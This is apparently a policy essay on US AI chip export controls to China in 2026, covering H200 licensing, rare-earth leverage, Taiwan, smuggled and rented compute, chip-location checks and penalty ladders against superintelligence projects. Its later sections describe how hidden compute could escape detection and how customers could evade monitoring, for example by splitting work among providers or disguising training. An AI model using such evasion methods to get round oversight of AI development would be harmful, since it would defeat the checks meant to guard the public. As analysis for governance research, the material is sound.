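In March, *Nvidia cracks Beijing’s nod for H200 chip sales* (Freifeld, Cherney and Mo, 2026) described Beijing's hesitation as the main barrier to the sales and cited a source who said the hesitation was over. Two months later Nvidia had still delivered nothing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, so either the source was wrong or Beijing changed its mind. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported little change by mid-July.

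The United States reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 H200s. When Beijing did admit some, it made companies keep most of their allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, most of the chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which could not supply enough power to run them.

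*Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. The sales were about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter. At $30,000 per chip, they would amount to 80,000 chips, or 2 to 3 per cent of China's estimated existing computing power.

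Beijing wanted to protect its own chipmakers and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in the H200. The American fee made that fear worse because Washington, to collect its share legally, had to route the chips through US territory, where Chinese officials could suspect tampering.

China hurt itself by turning away chips that its companies badly wanted, but the delay also helped its own chipmakers, so the refusal is only weak evidence of how much China would endure in a wider confrontation.

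### Were the controls for sale?

China's supporters and many critics of the controls can argue that China won, because it showed that it could hurt American industry as badly as the United States could hurt Chinese AI, and Washington then began selling licences. Friedlander (2026), in *The Limits of Great Power Economic Statecraft*, calls the chip licences a quid pro quo over rare earths. If she is right, another state that threatened others with AI could escape a chip embargo by controlling an input its opponents needed.

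Defenders of American policy can answer that the controls won concessions and that the United States gave up little in return. The United States suspended a six-week-old ownership rule, and China promised to free up minerals it had restricted for years. The Trump administration also did not approve Nvidia's request to sell China its better Blackwell chips. By late 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips.

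Each account has a weakness. Before the dispute, the United States could already buy most of the minerals that China released in November 2025, so it largely regained what it had lost. If China had demanded the H200 in exchange for rare earths, it would hardly have kept the chip out for eight months after Washington agreed.

Nvidia's interests may explain the chip licences better than either account. Bradford, Li and Waxman argue in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that commercial and political pressure at home restrains all sides in the contest over chips. By that reasoning, Washington might have relaxed its controls even if China had never restricted rare earth exports, because an American company wanted the sales and the government wanted a share of them. The controls would still have been negotiable, but mainly with Nvidia rather than China.

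Records of the negotiations would help to settle whether Friedlander's account is right. It is right if Chinese officials asked for chips and American officials offered them in return for minerals, and mostly wrong if the licences came from separate talks between Nvidia and the White House. Steady deliveries of minerals to American users, including arms makers, would show that China had made a real concession, whereas repeated delays would show that it had kept its leverage.

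The best test would be another mineral cut-off while the United States was tightening its controls on the most advanced chips. If the United States then relaxed those controls, it would show that China could force it to loosen even the core of the embargo. Washington's move in November 2026 to restrict rented computing power sets up such a test. So far the evidence suggests that China can get peripheral measures such as the ownership rule suspended, but not that it can obtain the best chips.

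There is also disagreement about how long China will keep this leverage. Friedlander thinks China could use the mineral threat only once, because buyers are now paying for other sources. That seems too optimistic for the next few years. According to the IEA, new mines take about eight years on average, and planned magnet factories outside China fall even further short of demand than planned mines and refineries. Each country's leverage will shrink as the other finds substitutes, which gives both a reason to use it early.

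### Does shared dependence protect Taiwan?

China could also respond to a chip embargo with force against Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Beijing regards the island as part of China and has never ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan's leaders sometimes speak of a "silicon shield", meaning that China and the United States both rely on the island's factories too much to risk a war there. If that is true, cutting China off from those factories gives it less reason to avoid a war.

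Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that if Chinese leaders came to believe the United States was about to gain an insurmountable lead in AI, they could see an attack on Taiwan as a way to stop it. China would lose few advanced AI chips beyond those it had already lost, while American companies would lose most of their supply.

The shield argument depends on China still having a lot to lose. American controls already deny China the best AI chips from Taiwan, and in 2026 Beijing refused many of the H200s it could have bought. Dependence on Taiwan for AI chips therefore restrains China less than it did in 2021, although China still buys other chips and chipmaking equipment from abroad.

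It also assumes that such losses would weigh heavily in a decision to go to war. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, doubts this, because Beijing might accept enormous economic costs if it thought it was losing any hope of unification. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick agree that politics will matter most. Russia invaded Ukraine despite the threat of chip controls, which supports this view.

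A rough calculation shows how an embargo could make war over Taiwan more attractive to Beijing without being decisive. Suppose Beijing values unification at 50 and expects a war to bring losses of 70, plus 10 in lost chips. War would leave it 30 worse off. An embargo takes away most of the chips in advance, so war would lose it only 2 more, and gives Beijing a gain of 5 from halting American AI. War would now leave it 17 worse off. The embargo weakens Beijing's reasons for restraint, but it would change Beijing's decision only if Beijing was already close to fighting for other reasons.

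Halting the American chip supply would not let China catch up quickly, either. Even at the Institute for Progress's higher estimate of its 2026 output, Huawei would need 43 years to match one year of American supply. Huawei's output should grow, but a war would probably cut off the imported memory, tools and parts it uses. The chips already in American data centres would also keep working. An attack on Taiwan could still stop the American lead from growing, which might be enough for a leader who expected superintelligence within a year or two.

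China's handling of the H200 suggests that its leaders do not expect American superintelligence soon. If they feared it, they would probably have taken every advanced chip they could get, whatever the effect on Huawei. This is only moderately reassuring, because Beijing might have counted on smuggled and rented chips instead, and its view could change.

### Would captured factories be useless?

Pham and Scholten argue that TSMC's suppliers protect Taiwan better than TSMC itself does. TSMC's most advanced production lines need American design software, Japanese chemicals and ASML's lithography machines, which in turn need German lasers and optics. An invader that seized the factories intact would still have to persuade all these suppliers to cooperate. Defense Priorities makes the same argument and calls the factories a "hollow prize". It adds that fighting could damage the factories and that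 a Chinese occupation would have trouble keeping the engineers.

For now, the claim that China could not replace these suppliers is well supported. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China will not have its own working extreme-ultraviolet machine before 2030. The suppliers would also very likely stop cooperating, since nearly all are in the United States or allied countries. ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the machines remotely, though nobody has tested whether this would work in a war.

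The argument is a weaker reason to expect peace in general. It shows that Beijing would gain little by capturing the factories, but China would not need to run them if it wanted to halt American AI. Their dependence on foreign suppliers would help with that aim, because it makes an invasion more likely to stop production for everyone. In 2022 a Chinese economist proposed that China "must seize TSMC" if it faced sanctions like those on Russia. That was one person's opinion, but it shows that severe sanctions could make an attack seem attractive to people who had not thought through what the factories need.

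A blockade is harder still to deter this way. China could stop chip shipments without landing troops, then let them resume in return for concessions, much as it did with magnets. Pham and Scholten accept that China might choose such methods, and think the supply chain deters them less than it deters a full invasion.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick judge that the United States is unlikely to gain real independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, because even chips made at TSMC's Arizona plant have to be sent to Taiwan for packaging.

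| | Until about 2030 | Later, if both countries' plans succeed |
|---|---|---|
| What a war would do to American AI | Cut off most new chips | Do less damage |
| What China could do with captured factories | Very little | Possibly run some of them with its own tools |
| What the United States would lose with Taiwan | Its main chip supply | Much less, so it might be less willing to fight |

China's motive to disrupt American AI is therefore strongest in the next few years. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note that Xi Jinping has ordered the army to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, though this doesn't mean he has decided to attack. Later, other restraints would weaken, because China would have less to fear from foreign suppliers and the United States would have less reason to defend Taiwan.

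Pham and Scholten conclude that broad export controls make war more likely in the long run, because they push China to end the dependence on foreign suppliers that now restrains it. They admit that this conclusion depends on considering the risk of war over many years, and that anyone who mainly fears a near-term conflict might prefer to keep the technological edge. Similarly, if dangerous AI could arrive before 2030, denying China advanced chips for a few years may be worth some loss of that restraint afterwards.

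One proposal is to use narrow controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for removal. Expiry dates are a poor fit for a state that imposes controls because it fears superintelligence, since the danger may last beyond those dates. Such a state could more easily accept conditions for removal, which would also give China a reason to wait that the 2025 measures did not provide.

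## Hidden computing power and the US rule of November 2026

Washington could count the H200s that it and Beijing argued over, because every sale needed a licence, but not the chips smuggled into China or rented by Chinese companies in other countries' data centres. If there were many of either, the chip controls denied China less computing power than one would infer from export records.

### How many chips smugglers moved

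Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total. ChinaTalk explains that analysts calculate a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100, so one newer chip can count as several.

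The lower end of the range is based on indictments and press investigations, which point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anything above that is an inference about undetected smuggling. Investigators and journalists have found a little under half of the smuggled computing power if the median is right, and less than a fifth if the highest figure is right.

An earlier working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist combined public evidence with a probabilistic model and estimated an even wider range, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips smuggled in 2024, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025). The paper attributes part of this uncertainty to the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, whose enforcement budget had shrunk in real terms while its duties grew (CNAS, 2025).

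Trade records offer a partial check on smuggling that does not depend on catching anyone. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At $30,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for at most 107,000 chips. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, so the gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it.

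Courts have confirmed far less smuggling. Savov's *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips* reported in December 2025 that the owner of a Houston company had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, or about 5,300 chips. That is less than 2 per cent of Epoch AI's documented total. By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Those are accusations, and most of the estimated smuggling has not led to a prosecution.

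### Computing power rented abroad

Renting computing power grew because it seemed to be legal. In October 2023 the Commerce Department barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the department did not specify whether this covered a foreign data centre that kept the chips and rented out their computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of AI chips.

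Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Chinese companies could also rent chips in the United States, but Carnegie thinks they mostly prefer other countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily there than abroad. If so, they valued privacy even when they believed they were acting legally.

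Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP) that rented chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. A quarter of IFP's total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents is about 1.15 million. IFP has also estimated that smuggled and rented chips together make up more than two-fifths of China's stock. Subtracting the rented quarter leaves at least 15 per cent, or roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, as smuggled chips, which is close to Epoch AI's median. This agreement is weaker evidence if IFP started from Epoch AI's figures.

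*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud* identifies no provider that shares its Chinese customers' total use with the public or the US government, although rented chips should be easier to count than smuggled ones because data centres bill their customers. China's rented share would be about 6 per cent of the world's AI computing power, small enough to go unnoticed within the providers' ordinary business.

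### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, shows how hard it is to tell renting from smuggling. It began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. It reportedly went on to buy more than $4 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Commerce has the pen’*. At $30,000 each, that is about 130,000 chips.

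Megaspeed openly rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia. It denies allegations that it also let some of its chips go on to China. American investigators have pursued the case since 2024 and inspected the company with Singapore's police in June 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to it that month. The Commerce and Justice departments described the investigation in November 2026 but announced no charges against Megaspeed or its former chief executive, Alice Huang. Singapore is examining whether someone made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and possibly beyond, and Malaysia has opened its own inquiry, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

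The US government had suspected Megaspeed, a large buyer, for two years without publicly establishing where its chips were or putting it on the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department and several others had wanted to list the company for months, but "Commerce has the pen". President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If that is true, Washington was tolerating suspected smuggling to protect the trade truce, and Beijing had reason to think that enforcement was negotiable too.

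In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, had helped Chinese companies evade export controls on Nvidia chips. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips had been diverted.

Jensen Huang's testimony to House committee leaders on 1 December did little to settle what happened to the chips. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat who questioned him, said Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips reached China illegally, but not that Nvidia's had, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee said Huang refused to say whether he stood by his earlier denials, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*.

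### Blackwell chips and a secret lithography machine

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's barred Blackwell chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that treats numerical patterns in the published weights of Chinese models as traces of Blackwell hardware. American officials had made similar claims before, without evidence that outsiders could examine.

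Weights are promising evidence because anyone can download them and repeat the analysis. Other researchers would need to check whether different chips or software could leave the same patterns. Even if the finding holds up, it would show only what kind of chip a developer used. Renting a Blackwell in Malaysia had seemed legal, but that chip would presumably leave the same trace as one smuggled to Shanghai.

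China's reported secret lithography programme could matter more in the long run, since hidden chipmaking machines would let factories produce chips for years. Reuters reported in December 2025, citing unnamed sources, that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine. It could generate the light but had not yet made working chips. In a November 2026 interview with the Global Times, the telecoms expert Xiang Ligang still described the most advanced lithography machines as a bottleneck for China. His description is consistent with a prototype that is years from production, but he would be unlikely to reveal a state secret if he knew one.

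### What the rule of 16 November requires

The rule requires a licence above 12 million TPP for data centres that serve companies from China and other restricted countries. National Law Review (2026) explains that a company cannot avoid the threshold by dividing its use among data centres that share workloads, because the rule adds those together.

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold comes to about 750 chips:

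12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) provides an independent check, equating 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s, or 15,800 TPP per chip. At $30,000 a chip, 758 H100s cost about $23 million, so the rule applies to customers far smaller than the few companies training frontier models. WilmerHale notes that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the new rule formally repeals, would have let exporters send more than twice as much without a licence.

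Chip suppliers must also find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not tell them, the rule presumes that the supplier knew of a violation. The rule still applies after delivery, so an operator needs permission to start renting installed chips to a restricted customer. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, which mainly helps shopping and social media companies.

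Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence regardless of the user, because the US government considers chips more likely to be diverted there. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if their suppliers report the buyer, end users, chip type, quantity and total processing performance (TPP) each month. Adding these five countries brings the number under such licensing to about 45, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

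Some of the burden falls on friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for chip designers in Israel, for example, because the rule also tightens the conditions under which foundries may make advanced chips for them.

The rule may not survive a challenge in court. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill, not yet law, to give it power over remote access, which suggests that the agency doubted it already had that power. BIS now says that some of this renting has been illegal since 2023, and invites companies that broke the earlier rule to report themselves.

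### A signal from a divided government

The Commerce Department released the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, and it took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. In September the two governments had agreed to start a dialogue on AI risks, and the American trade representative said he had kept security-related export controls out of the trade talks, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). The Chinese government could see a tighter control three days before the next meeting as a deliberate show of resolve.

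The cost of that signal depends on which forecast is right. The investment bank Jefferies predicted that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the rule would not reduce revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips. If Kress is right, a government with little resolve could have issued the same rule. Washington did risk Chinese retaliation, which is more serious than lost revenue, but it also gained from denying China the rented chips.

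Beijing also had reason to think the rule was aimed at an American audience. It appeared days after Huang's resignation and two weeks after Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which made the split with Commerce public.

Trump seemed less committed than his officials. He reportedly put off tougher limits and told journalists he did not think "you want to insult China just before you get there" (Head Topics, *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). That week he also suggested that China might be allowed to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at Natixis, thinks Beijing blames these divisions for the new controls and so has an incentive to stay close to the president (NDTV, *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks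 To Contain Chip War*). A signal of resolve would instead have persuaded Beijing that no one in Washington would relent.

Congress may do more than Trump to make the policy credible. Members of both parties attacked the administration for weak enforcement, so dropping the rule would now hurt it politically. That is an audience cost in Fearon's sense, even though Trump made no pledge. The House has passed the remote-access bill, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips, having Commerce track chips, and making allies such as the Netherlands and Japan match American limits on chipmaking tools. None of these is yet law. If Congress did write the controls into law, a president could not easily promise to remove them, as with the Cuban embargo.

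### Beijing's reply and the end of Hopper shipments

China's commerce ministry objected on 17 November that the rule interfered with normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies. It threatened countermeasures without naming any. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", which suggests he expects it to deny his company something.

Two days later Xi welcomed Trump warmly, and China's account of their meeting did not mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" and promised more cooperation on AI. Xi said that disagreements they could not settle should not be allowed to escalate.

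Beijing kept its leverage despite this restraint. The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* reports that Chinese rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. That is some evidence that China gave up less in that year's truce than the White House claimed. China's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States was due to expire in late November, so Beijing could retaliate by letting it lapse, without announcing anything new.

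Kress announced the halt in licensed shipments of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, on the day of the ministry's protest, and left them out of Nvidia's sales forecast. The halt probably denied China little, because Beijing had already refused most H200s. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the $2.4 billion of Hopper chips Nvidia said it had sold to China in the quarter. Earlier deliveries were negligible, so the 600,000 figure looks too high unless Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the sales.

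The halt may not last. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that in early December Huang repeated to Congress Nvidia's usual argument against a ban. But days earlier Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, had said that Washington would tighten its controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Because that threat depends on confirmation, it gives anyone holding such chips another reason to hide them.

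### How much could stay hidden

Suppose the United States estimates that China has one million H100-equivalents, and the true number could be 10 per cent higher. Then 100,000 could go unseen. Their output in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, by utilisation (the share of peak speed that the run achieves) and by its length in seconds. At 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds:

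100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

The hidden chips could do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. The hidden chips could therefore do about 15 times the computation used to train GPT-4, or three-fifths of that used to train Grok 4.

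The hidden chips would probably not be enough to match the leading models of late 2026. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a doubling of frontier training compute about every six months. At that rate, the leading training run seventeen months after Grok 4 would use about 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations, nearly 12 times as many as the hidden run. A state could narrow the gap by training for longer or through distillation. It could also use the hidden chips to run an existing model, which takes far less computing power than training a new one.

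An error of 10 per cent is very optimistic, however. The table repeats the calculation with the gaps in published estimates.

| What an outsider might miss | H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| One customer just under the new rule's threshold | 758 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 per cent of one million | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Smuggled chips, if Epoch AI's upper figure is right rather than its median | 940,000 | 2.9 × 10²⁷ |
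| China's total, if ChinaTalk's upper figure is right rather than its central one | 2,000,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁷ |

The last two rows exaggerate the danger from any single project, because many companies in many places hold these chips. A government would have to gather them or link them over fast networks, and other countries might notice. Still, the uncertainty about China's total amounts to enough computing power for a frontier training run.

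The chips would also need power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them could use about 70 megawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal a data centre by its heat, but power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation. Nobody has published how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

### Locating chips and identifying users

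One proposal for tracking chips is to have a trusted server send each chip a message that only that chip can answer, and measure how long the reply takes. Optical fibre carries a signal about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, nearly 2,000 kilometres from China, that chip cannot be in China. A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, since a poor connection could also cause the delay.

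Checks on where chips are located would help against smuggling but not against renting, because a user in Shenzhen can rent a chip that stays in Malaysia. Checks on customers can reveal that user, but they do nothing about a chip that has left the data centre. Ansari warns that a customer could also split its work among several providers so that none of them would see all of it. Sellers would therefore need both kinds of check and a way to compare their records.

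Neither method measures what a chip is used for. Software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but researchers have not systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. Meters built into the chips would be harder to fool. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough metered chips to come into use. Counting from April 2026, enough would be in use by late 2031 at the earliest. Chips already in China would remain unmetered, and Chinese officials who suspect that the H200 has hidden vulnerabilities would be reluctant to buy chips that report to a foreign server.

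### Whether controls cause concealment

Chip controls create smuggling, because buyers have no need to smuggle chips they can import lawfully. A company that wants chips for a shopping assistant then has the same reason to hide its purchase that a secret military laboratory has. The number of hidden chips is therefore poor evidence that a government is hiding a dangerous project.

Ordinary buyers who hide their chips also make such a project harder to identify. Suppose one government laboratory would hide its chips whatever the rules were. If only one other buyer hides chips, an inspector who discovers a hidden data centre has an even chance of having found the laboratory. If a ban leads 49 commercial buyers to hide theirs, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. The sender would then have to investigate many more sites or treat each discovery as less alarming.

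Iran, which built its first enrichment plant in secret before the UN sanctions, lends some support to the rival view that a determined government hides its work anyway. For Chinese computing power, the evidence points more towards the controls as the cause of the concealment. Most of the known concealment involves companies or smugglers seeking chips for commercial use, and the companies rented chips in large numbers when they thought it was legal. They also apparently wanted to avoid American data centres, which suggests they wanted some privacy regardless of the controls. None of this rules out a separate state project, which would leave much less evidence.

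Export controls can both improve and weaken a government's ability to measure a rival's computing power. The November rule's monthly reports and ownership checks should give Washington much better information about customers who comply. ChinaTalk argues that without such checks the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power. But customers who want to stay out of those records may turn to intermediaries or to chips made in China. DeepSeek already plans to train its next major model mainly on Huawei chips in 2027, according to Singh. American export records will not include those chips, so analysts will have to estimate their number from what Chinese factories can make.

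Licensed H200s bound for China passed through the United States, where a third party tested them, so Washington could know how many left and who bought them. More licensed sales would have improved its count of China's chips but weakened the effort to deny China computing power. A government that mainly fears a secret project might accept that trade-off for older chips, but a licence shows only who bought a chip, and the buyer may not keep it.

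Penalties for past violations could make it even harder to count chips in the future. If China and the United States ever agreed to limit AI projects, each would need to declare its chips. A Chinese company that declared smuggled chips would be giving American prosecutors evidence against itself and its suppliers. Companies that rented chips abroad may have a similar worry, now that BIS considers some of that renting to have been illegal since 2023. An agreement to declare chips would therefore probably have to include an amnesty for owners who obtained them illegally.

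## Proposed penalty ladders against dangerous AI projects

A penalty ladder is a set of measures, announced in advance, that become more severe the longer a target ignores them. Four proposals would use one in a dispute over AI, but they differ on whether it should include economic measures.

In 2025 a group of researchers proposed an agreement for middle powers, countries that can neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop the United States or China from racing. The same year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably be catastrophic for humanity, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, describes a standoff in which rivals threaten to sabotage each other's projects.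 Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* addresses a narrower problem, Chinese companies that copy American models, but its steps are the most detailed of the four proposals.

| Proposal | Trigger | Steps | Who acts | How the pressure ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-power agreement | Dangerous AI research outside a shared inspection system | Tighter export controls, targeted sanctions, broad embargo, full isolation | All members at once | The target joins the inspection system |
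| MIRI's draft treaty | Credible evidence of work towards ASI | Trade, asset and visa restrictions, an appeal to the UN Security Council, then force | Any member | The work has verifiably stopped |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | A project that could dominate rivals or escape control | Espionage, sabotage, wider hostilities | Any rival state | Rivals open their projects to inspection |
| Distillation plan | Mass copying through fraudulent accounts | Entity List, limits on cloud services and finance, full blocking sanctions | The US government | The companies verifiably stop |

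### What each proposal would do

The middle-power agreement ties a countermeasure to each red line, so a target knows the consequences of a breach in advance. Even before any breach, members would restrict sales of AI hardware and software to all non-members and purchases of AI services from them. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence, arguing that sufficiently dangerous research is equivalent to an imminent armed attack.

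The agreement would take effect once its members had 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. Its designers think this is enough to put pressure on a superpower, yet reachable without one. The population condition is harder to meet. The European Union, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have more than a quarter of world GDP but less than a tenth of the population, so they would need India or several other populous countries. The conditions don't cover chip supply, so the agreement could take effect without the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea, and have little power over anyone's AI.

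MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Members must also move any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A customer with about 758 H100s, just under the threshold in the US rule of November 2026, could do it in 39 days. To enforce the treaty, members would have to find projects that American controls now allow without a licence.

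If one member suspects another of a breach, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, can then require more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. Under Article XII, which covers both members and outsiders, members are to try economic measures and diplomacy before force, except in emergencies, and to use force only as a last resort. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the Council acts by unanimous consent, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Another member could still act alone under Article XII.

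The ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* has no economic step. It runs from espionage through covert and open sabotage to attacks on data centres and, at the top, wider hostilities. Export controls appear in a separate chapter on non-proliferation, which mainly aims to keep AI chips from terrorists and small pariah states, although one example concerns smuggling to China. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney also separates sanctions and export controls from sabotage, describing them as pressure not directly related to AI. That description fits bank sanctions better than chip controls. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) come closest to an economic step in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, where they write that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

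The omission leaves a state with no public measure between spying on a rival and attacking its project. A chip embargo would fit there, since it is public and does no physical damage.

The distillation plan responds to disclosures in February 2026, when Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The Just Security plan would first add the three companies to the Entity List. They could still rent chips abroad or set up new subsidiaries, which other Chinese companies have done within weeks of being listed. The second phase would therefore bar American cloud providers from supplying them with computing power for training, and impose sanctions on the executives, engineers and middlemen involved. If the companies still refused to stop, Washington would impose full blocking sanctions on them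 and threaten foreign cloud providers with the same sanctions.

Washington has since restricted chip rentals by Chinese companies in general. This denies the three companies computing power sooner, but it also uses up much of a penalty the plan would have held in reserve. The companies could not get the restriction lifted by ending their distillation.

### The case for starting small

A small first step puts little burden on members, so more of them should be willing to take it. They can also reverse it more easily if the alarm was false, and they can still threaten harsher penalties. This argument assumes that members can see a breach and act together, that each step hurts the target before the project succeeds, and that the target believes complying will end the pressure.

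A conclusion that depends on several plausible premises can still be unlikely. If each of the four premises has an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 41 per cent. In a similar calculation for sabotage, Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American ASI to disempower it, 60 per cent that it would then delay the project by at least six months, and 60 per cent that the United States would back down, for a combined chance of about 25 per cent. The figures are personal judgements, and the premises are not fully independent. For example, a coalition with clear evidence of a breach would find it easier to act together.

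### Seeing the breach

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because new algorithms or better use of data may matter just as much. An observer might see a country stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence, or miss a project that depended on a new model design. Intelligence agencies could also miss a breakthrough because it came too fast or because the work was spread over many laboratories. Spying more aggressively could itself start a conflict, especially if the spies also steal research.

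Suppose that 2 of the world's 100 largest data-centre programmes are dangerous, and that intelligence agencies detect 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the rest. On average, they would flag 1.8 dangerous programmes and 4.9 harmless ones, so nearly three in four alarms would be false. A penalty ladder handles false alarms much better than immediate sabotage because it can start with a demand for inspection backed by a modest restriction, but it does nothing about undetected dangerous programmes.

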